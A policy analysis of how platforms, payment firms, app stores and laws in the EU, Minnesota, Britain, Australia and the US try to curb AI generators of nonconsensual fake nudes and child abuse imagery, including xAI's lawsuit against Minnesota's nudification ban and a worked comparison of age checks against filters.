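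For ethical reasons, the researchers made no pictures with these models. They relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions, many of which indicated a sexual purpose even though Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people. Their figures therefore measure which models were available, not how many fake nudes people made, and exclude anything people share privately.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people. The site rates its content with labels borrowed from American film ratings, and Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban "regardless of context or rating", including to content rated PG or PG-13. A rating describes what a viewer will see, so even an accurate PG label on a model of a real woman doesn't show whether she consented to the model.

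Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the banned models, and users copied them during that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where people had posted them under bland names such as "Test model". Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so about one in ten had reappeared on that one site. The ban made most of the models harder for newcomers to get, but it had much less effect on the users who had archived them, whose Discord channel had hundreds of members.

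Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but they didn't explicitly prohibit models of real people. Many such models could have lawful uses. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin and might be used for satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

The site could have blocked exact copies fairly easily. Civitai identifies every model by a hash, a long number calculated from the file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes whatever their names. 404 Media found the copies using a list of deleted models and their hashes from two University of Zurich researchers. If hosting sites shared such lists, each could refuse files that another had banned, though they would first have to agree on what to ban.

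Australia has pushed Hugging Face further. In November 2025 eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about its compliance. Australians had downloaded models from such sites and used them to create sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk of their uploaded models being misused to make this material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

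Through Hugging Face, the regulator can deal with one large, identifiable company instead of thousands of anonymous uploaders. But Hugging Face only has to act once it becomes aware of a breach, which is less likely when files have bland names. As eSafety describes them, the new terms concern children and terrorism, so they add no protection for an adult woman whose ex-boyfriend uploads a model that generates images of her. The existing rule on consent might help her if the model's purpose is obvious.

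### Payment companies

Payment companies changed Civitai's rules faster than any regulator did. Under pressure from them in early 2025, the site banned depictions of incest and self-harm and a group of fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Britain made it a crime to possess pornography depicting incest only in November 2026. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai still lost card payments from 23 May, so customers could no longer buy memberships or the site's own currency. Civitai described its ban on depictions of real people as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment firms.

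A rival site, Tensor.Art, then "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes. In effect, card processors were deciding what adults around the world could easily get. The BBFC tells a film distributor what to cut, but a site that a processor drops has to guess how much more to remove, and its users have no say. These restrictions happened to protect many depicted people, but a processor worried about its reputation could as easily have removed the work of the queer artists whom other filters already frustrate.

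Suppliers of computing power have similar influence over hosted generators. After 404 Media reported on sexual images that Civitai's users were making, Civitai's supplier OctoML first blocked explicit pictures and then stopped working with the company (404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* includes both companies' responses). Suppliers don't have this influence over someone who runs a model on his own computer at home.

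A user doesn't need to pay anyone for a free file. Payment companies matter only because hosting sites need other income, such as memberships or paid requests. Civitai let users offer "bounties" to people who would make what they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected every public request over 14 months and found that tools for steering AI models dominated the market. A customer who buys one of these tools may pay only once, instead of having to return for more pictures.

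Sites can also stop taking cards. According to its competitor Sogni, Civitai moved its mature content in April 2026 to a separate site that accepts only cryptocurrency. If so, card companies can no longer pressure that site, and the site has lost a cheap way to check ages, because a cryptocurrency payment, unlike a credit card payment, doesn't show that the payer is an adult.

### App stores and search engines

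App stores have more control over what people install on phones than on computers. Apple and Google can reject an app that runs a model on the phone, just as they can reject a nudify app, but they would make the same mistakes with ratings. Removing an app later is less effective than rejecting it, because banned apps kept working on phones that already had them in the Tech Transparency Project's tests. An app that contained the whole model would not need an internet connection to keep working.

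By October 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws requiring app stores to verify ages and block minors' downloads unless a parent approves, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. A parent who has to approve each download can at least ask what the app is for. But most people who run image models use desktop or laptop computers, where they can download the files from a website.

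Search engines can make such a website harder to find by removing links to it. Australia's regulator told one nudify company that search engines might have to do this, a serious threat to a business that needs a stream of new customers. Removing links would do less against the copied Civitai models, because the people sharing them had their own directory and nobody could find the models by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. A search engine can keep a teenager from finding such a directory by chance, but it can do little if a friend sends him the link.

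### Age signals from the operating system

An operating system remains on the user's device after a download, so in principle it could tell a program the user's age every time the program starts. California will try something like this from 1 January 2027. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), operating system companies must ask for the user's age or birth date at account setup. The system then sends apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. App developers must request the signal and treat it as the main evidence of the user's age. Intentional violations carry penalties of up to $7,500 for each affected child.

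The signal reveals very little about the user, a great advantage over a passport scan, but nobody verifies the age. The Act relies on a parent to enter it. A parent who sets up a child's phone has good reason to enter the correct age, but a 15-year-old who sets up his own computer may not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the Act, says that a minor willing to lie can easily get past a request for a birth date. Ofcom rejects self-declaration for pornography sites for the same reason. The signal also describes the computer's main user, so a child who borrows a parent's laptop will count as an adult.

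The amending law, signed in September 2026, exempts from the Act anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute it. CyberInsider (2026) expects this to cover conventional versions of Linux, a free alternative to Windows. Linux developers had objected that the duty didn't suit them. ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) explains that the difficulty arises because the scheme assumes an identifiable operator whom the state can hold accountable. Downloadable models present the same difficulty.

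Lawmakers also dropped a plan to extend the signals to browsers and websites, which EFF, a digital rights group, had opposed as a threat to speech and privacy. A hosting site could still count as an app store, because the Act defines one broadly enough to include a website that distributes other developers' applications. But a model file can't run by itself, and the new law (CalMatters legislative tracker, 2026) excludes both components not offered to consumers as stand-alone programs and stores for add-ons that run only inside another application. On a natural reading, neither a model nor a LoRA add-on is an application.

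If the program that opens the model is offered through a covered store, its developer might have to request the signal when someone downloads and launches it. The signal might show that the user is aged 13 to 15, but the Act itself doesn't require the program to refuse him a picture. Another law would have to require that. If the program is open source, anyone may lawfully publish a version that works differently.

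### The arguments for and against open release

Much of the evidence on how filters fail exists because researchers had direct access to the models. Outsiders could not repeat Friedrich and colleagues' training experiments on a model that a company offers only through a website. They can still test such a model by sending it requests, but the company may change the model overnight or close their accounts.

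Artists such as Cole and Grierson also need models that will accept material that commercial services reject. In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) studied more than 230,000 models on Civitai. They credit customisation with "unprecedented creative opportunities" but are very critical of what many users do with it.

Privacy may be an ordinary adult's strongest reason to run a downloaded model. Adults who make lawful sexual images at home don't have to give a company their passports or a record of what they asked for. A hosted service can promise to protect such records, but a model running on a home computer doesn't send them to anyone. The same privacy protects a man making fake nudes of his neighbour, and no technical measure can withhold it from him while preserving it for lawful users.

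The case for restricting open release starts with its permanence. If a hosted generator makes illegal pictures, the company can correct it the same day. A developer who discovers the same fault in a downloadable model can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Requiring more testing before an open release than before a hosted launch would therefore make sense, and the tests should include what the model does after further training.

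Withholding a future model could prevent some harm, even though Stable Diffusion has been on home computers since 2022. Defenders of openness can reply that it is too late, and that restricting the next model would burden researchers and artists while abusers carried on with the old ones. However, Hawkins and colleagues found that the creation of deepfake variants accelerated after Flux came out, so people evidently saw some advantage in the newer model. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as the tools became easier to use, and more variants don't necessarily mean more victims.

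The choice is easier for add-ons than for general models. People can use a general model to illustrate a cookery book or make a fake nude, and its developer can't know which they will do. An add-on trained on one woman's face has a much narrower purpose, and her name is often on the file. A host can refuse to publish it without evidence of her consent, whatever the downloader's age. This rule would block some satire unless the host made an exception for politicians, but it would leave general models available to researchers and artists.

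## Laws that ban the tool or the picture for everyone

Several governments have passed or promised laws that apply regardless of the user's age, just as a hosting site that refuses to publish an AI model of a real woman doesn't need to know how old the downloader is. Some of these laws make it an offence to make or share certain pictures, and others make it illegal for a company to offer a generator that makes them.

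Minnesota legislators heard evidence that an age limit would not be enough. In February 2026, three women told a committee that one man had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which defends the resulting law in court, describes him as someone they knew and trusted. He had been a friend of two of the families for about 20 years, so he would have passed any age check.

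### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more in 2026, and these new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

Neither ban has an exception for adult users. One protects real people of any age. It covers supplying or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexual activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which EU law defines broadly enough to include realistic images of children who don't exist.

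A company may not supply a generator intended to make such pictures. The ban covers other generators only if the pictures are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures and correct any misuse that comes to light.

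The regulation's introductory notes suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and finished pictures, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Like the Australian standard, the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Because safeguards must match the state of the art, a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years.

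The list does not include age checks, though a regulator might count an age limit as one of the "usage restrictions" it does include. But an age limit could not be adequate by itself, because adults could still generate the banned pictures.

A typical unfiltered hosted generator therefore can't comply. If a user uploads a colleague's photo and asks for a nude, the generator makes one. The result is foreseeable, anyone can repeat it, and nothing is in place to prevent it. A generator that could draw only crude cartoons might escape the rule on real people, which covers only realistic depictions. A generator whose developer had filtered all nudity out of the training data might also escape it, but it would no longer be unfiltered.

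A nudify service's one possible way to stay open is to require the depicted person's consent. According to the notes, a system intended for intimate pictures should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. A face match like the one that could satisfy the Texas consent rule might be enough, but few of the service's current customers could get the consent.

The rule on real people doesn't cover pictures of invented adults or swimwear pictures in which the intimate parts are covered. It also allows edits that don't make an intimate picture more revealing, such as changing the background. A company that tests its safeguards by trying to make its generator produce child abuse material can rely on a defence if national law provides one.

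The ban applies to users only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", also excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour for himself therefore probably doesn't break the AI Act, though the company that supplied the generator may have. His conduct is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publicly sharing such pictures, but it doesn't require them to criminalise making one and keeping it private.

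It is less clear how the AI Act applies to downloadable models. The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, so someone who posts only the model's files could argue that they haven't supplied a system. The notes mention open-source releases only to say that how a system is released affects which corrections are reasonable. Courts may also have to decide what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a separate image checker hardly seems significant. Training an add-on with 20 photos of one woman takes more effort, though many hobbyists can do it at home.

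A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission enforces the prohibitions when a generator is built into one of the largest platforms, as Grok is on X. It will look first at the risk assessments the platform must already produce under the Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle found that none of X's published reports assessed Grok.

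*Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing from the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the EU ban extends to general-purpose generators. It advises their makers to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers to screen requests and output. 5Rights, a children's rights group that campaigned for the ban, welcomed it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but calls the new prohibitions rushed. It also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are banned in the EU.

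### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Legislators voted for the law 197 to 1, the governor signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service" from letting users nudify a picture or doing it for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising a service that does this. To "nudify" means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original photo did not show. The picture must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

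The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, such as a conventional photo editor. It has no exemption for consent, and it applies whatever the user's age and whether or not the company knew about the picture or tried to prevent it. Because the law forbids letting people "download" a service for this purpose, it may also cover some downloadable models, if someone still controls them.

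A company can owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The British and Australian age-check orders give her no claim against the company.

The EU and Minnesota agree about a typical fake nude, but they differ on several other pictures that an adult might ask an AI tool to make:

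| Realistic picture | Within the EU ban? | Within the Minnesota ban? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague made nude without her consent | Yes | Yes |
| The user made nude, from the user's own photo | No | Yes |
| A clothed colleague put in skimpy swimwear | No | Yes, on the state's own reading |
| A male politician made shirtless | Probably not | Disputed |
| A nude adult who doesn't exist | No | No |

Minnesota's ban is wider mainly because it uses the list of intimate parts from the state's criminal law. That list includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", without distinguishing between men and women.

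### The arguments over Minnesota's law

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It did not dispute that Minnesota may try to stop people spreading fake nudes of real people without consent. Its complaint, which The Center Square quotes, objects that the law contains no requirement of knowledge or intent and is "keyed solely to whether a user succeeded". A company with strict rules and a good filter is liable for each picture that gets through. If users made 100,000 of them, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion, a figure that xAI's lawyers used, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law*.

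xAI's main constitutional argument is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids too much speech that the First Amendment protects along with the speech the state may ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives the example of a person who wants an AI picture of herself in a bikini. Satirists are affected too, if they want a realistic picture of a politician with his shirt off.

Masnick (2026) makes the same case in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, on the technology site Techdirt, while calling for nudify apps and their users to be shunned. He compares the new law with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld the older law in 2020 because it was narrow. It covered only people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism and medical treatment.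 The new law applies regardless of intent or consent, and its only exemption is the one for technical skill.

The state replies that it is regulating a product feature, which is conduct and not speech. On this view, Grok's image tool is like software for breaking copy protection, which courts have allowed governments to restrict because of what it does. The state also denies that xAI can speak for its users, since xAI says it bans them for making these pictures. And it argues that existing laws act too late, because somebody has to find the picture before a platform can remove it, and police have to identify the person who made it. xAI's own figures support this argument, since in 2026 alone the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children.

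The state's answers on particular pictures are weaker. It says that couples who want nude pictures of each other can use a camera, which is true but doesn't explain why the state needs to forbid the AI version. It also says that parody is exempt because nobody would believe it, but the law's test is only whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. A viewer may know that a politician never entered a boxing ring and still believe that the bare chest in the picture is his.

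The state also cites the 2020 decision as proof that the Constitution doesn't protect nonconsensual sexual images. But in the passages Masnick quotes, the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. It upheld the older law under strict scrutiny. If judges apply that test to the new law, the missing consent exception will be hard to defend. *Paxton* does little to help the state, because the Texas law upheld in that case still lets adults see the material.

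The state has a stronger case when it comes to the fake nudes that prompted the law. California lost much of its law on election deepfakes in court, but a guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota probably had a better case because California had restricted political speech. To get the whole law struck down, xAI must also show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the company has offered little evidence of how often people make the harmless pictures it describes.

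No court has yet ruled on these arguments. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex", but he decided the matter on other grounds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

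xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, paused enforcement during the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges evidently took the appeal seriously, but nobody can tell which argument persuaded them.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that the law still led xAI to alter Grok in the state before Frank's September ruling. xAI had told the court that it could switch off image editing selectively, which makes it harder to argue that compliance is impossible. If Minnesota loses, its legislature could try a narrower law, much like the EU's, that allows consensual pictures and gives companies credit for good safeguards.

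### The Take It Down Act and the British and Australian plans

The main federal law on fake nudes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, bans publishing them. Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate picture of an identifiable adult, whether real or convincingly AI-generated, without that person's consent faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the picture shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

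The Act doesn't ban generators or require them to have filters. It works best for pictures on a public platform, where the person depicted might find them. A nudify service that sends one picture to one customer may never publish anything in the Act's sense, but the customer commits the offence if he posts it.

Britain has gone further against the person who makes the picture. Since February, it has been an offence there to create an intimate image without consent, even if nobody shares it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April, also made it an offence to possess or supply a generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This doesn't make it illegal to own a general-purpose generator just because someone could misuse it.

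In December 2025 the British government promised to ban the creation and supply of nudification tools as well. In January, during the outcry over Grok, it said it would do this through the same bill. Ministers can bring different parts of such an Act into force on different dates, as they did with the pornography offences that took effect in November. The government also proposed letting approved organisations test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Without such permission, a tester could commit a crime by producing an image that shows a safeguard is faulty.

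Australia's government has also promised to ban nudify tools, but in mid-2026 eSafety was still relying on its existing powers. A ban like the EU's would close the relaunched services unless they could show that the people in the photos had consented.

### Wholly fictional images in American law

Countries differ most over sexual images of children who don't exist. British, Australian and EU law can all treat them as child abuse material. American law is more complicated because the Supreme Court has tied the First Amendment exception for child pornography to the abuse of real children.

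In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down part of a federal law that banned images appearing to show minors in sexual situations, even if no real child was involved. The trade association that brought the case later challenged the Texas age checks. The Court reasoned that governments may ban child pornography because making it abuses a child, and that an image made without a child involves no such abuse. The decision left in place a separate rule on altered pictures of real, identifiable children.

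Congress responded in 2003 with narrower rules. One covers computer-generated images that viewers couldn't distinguish from pictures of a real minor. Another covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, and applies even if the minor doesn't exist. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but a work is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value.

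*United States v. Anderegg* is an early test of how the obscenity rule applies to AI-generated images. Federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a minor. In February 2025 a district judge dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material at home. He let the other charges stand, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

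That reasoning could help someone who keeps such images on a home computer, but it would not help a company running a hosted generator. The company makes the image on its own machines and sends it to a customer, so it is producing and distributing the image, even if the customer only uses it privately. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company acted knowingly, which is difficult if software handles every request. An operator would find it harder to claim ignorance if it advertised that it had no filter and then received complaints about illegal images.

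### Why an age check can't replace a filter

The table assumes that a hosted generator receives 10,000 requests for fake nudes of real people, 1,000 of them from under-18s. Without a filter, it fulfils every request it accepts. Its age check makes no errors, and its filter fails 0.5% of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's filter with hostile prompts on sexual themes. The last column applies Minnesota's maximum penalty, as if the law were in force.

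| Controls | Fake nudes made | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $5 billion |
| Age check only | 9,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Filter only | 50 | $25 million |
| Both | 45 | $22.5 million |

The split between adults and children is invented, but the age check would prevent more pictures than the filter only if under-18s made more than 99.5% of the requests. The filter's figure may overstate how well a filter would work on a generator that permits adult content. OpenAI's filters block sexual pictures in general, whereas this generator would have to recognise which nudes show a real person, and it would probably miss more of those.

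The company with both controls is still liable under Minnesota's law for the 45 pictures that got through. EU law gives it a good defence if its filter is as effective as the best available and it fixes failures when it learns of them. The company with only an age check has no such defence under either law.

A company selling lawful pornography could meet the EU's requirements without blocking all nudity. It might refuse to edit photos of people, block the names of real people, and check finished pictures for recognisable faces and for anyone who looks like a child. These are all filters, even if the company advertises its generator as "uncensored". In Britain it would also need an age check, because the pictures it allowed would still be pornography.

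Bans on tools have less effect on a man who has already downloaded a model. The British ban on making the picture applies to him, but police are unlikely to discover a picture that he makes at home and never shares.
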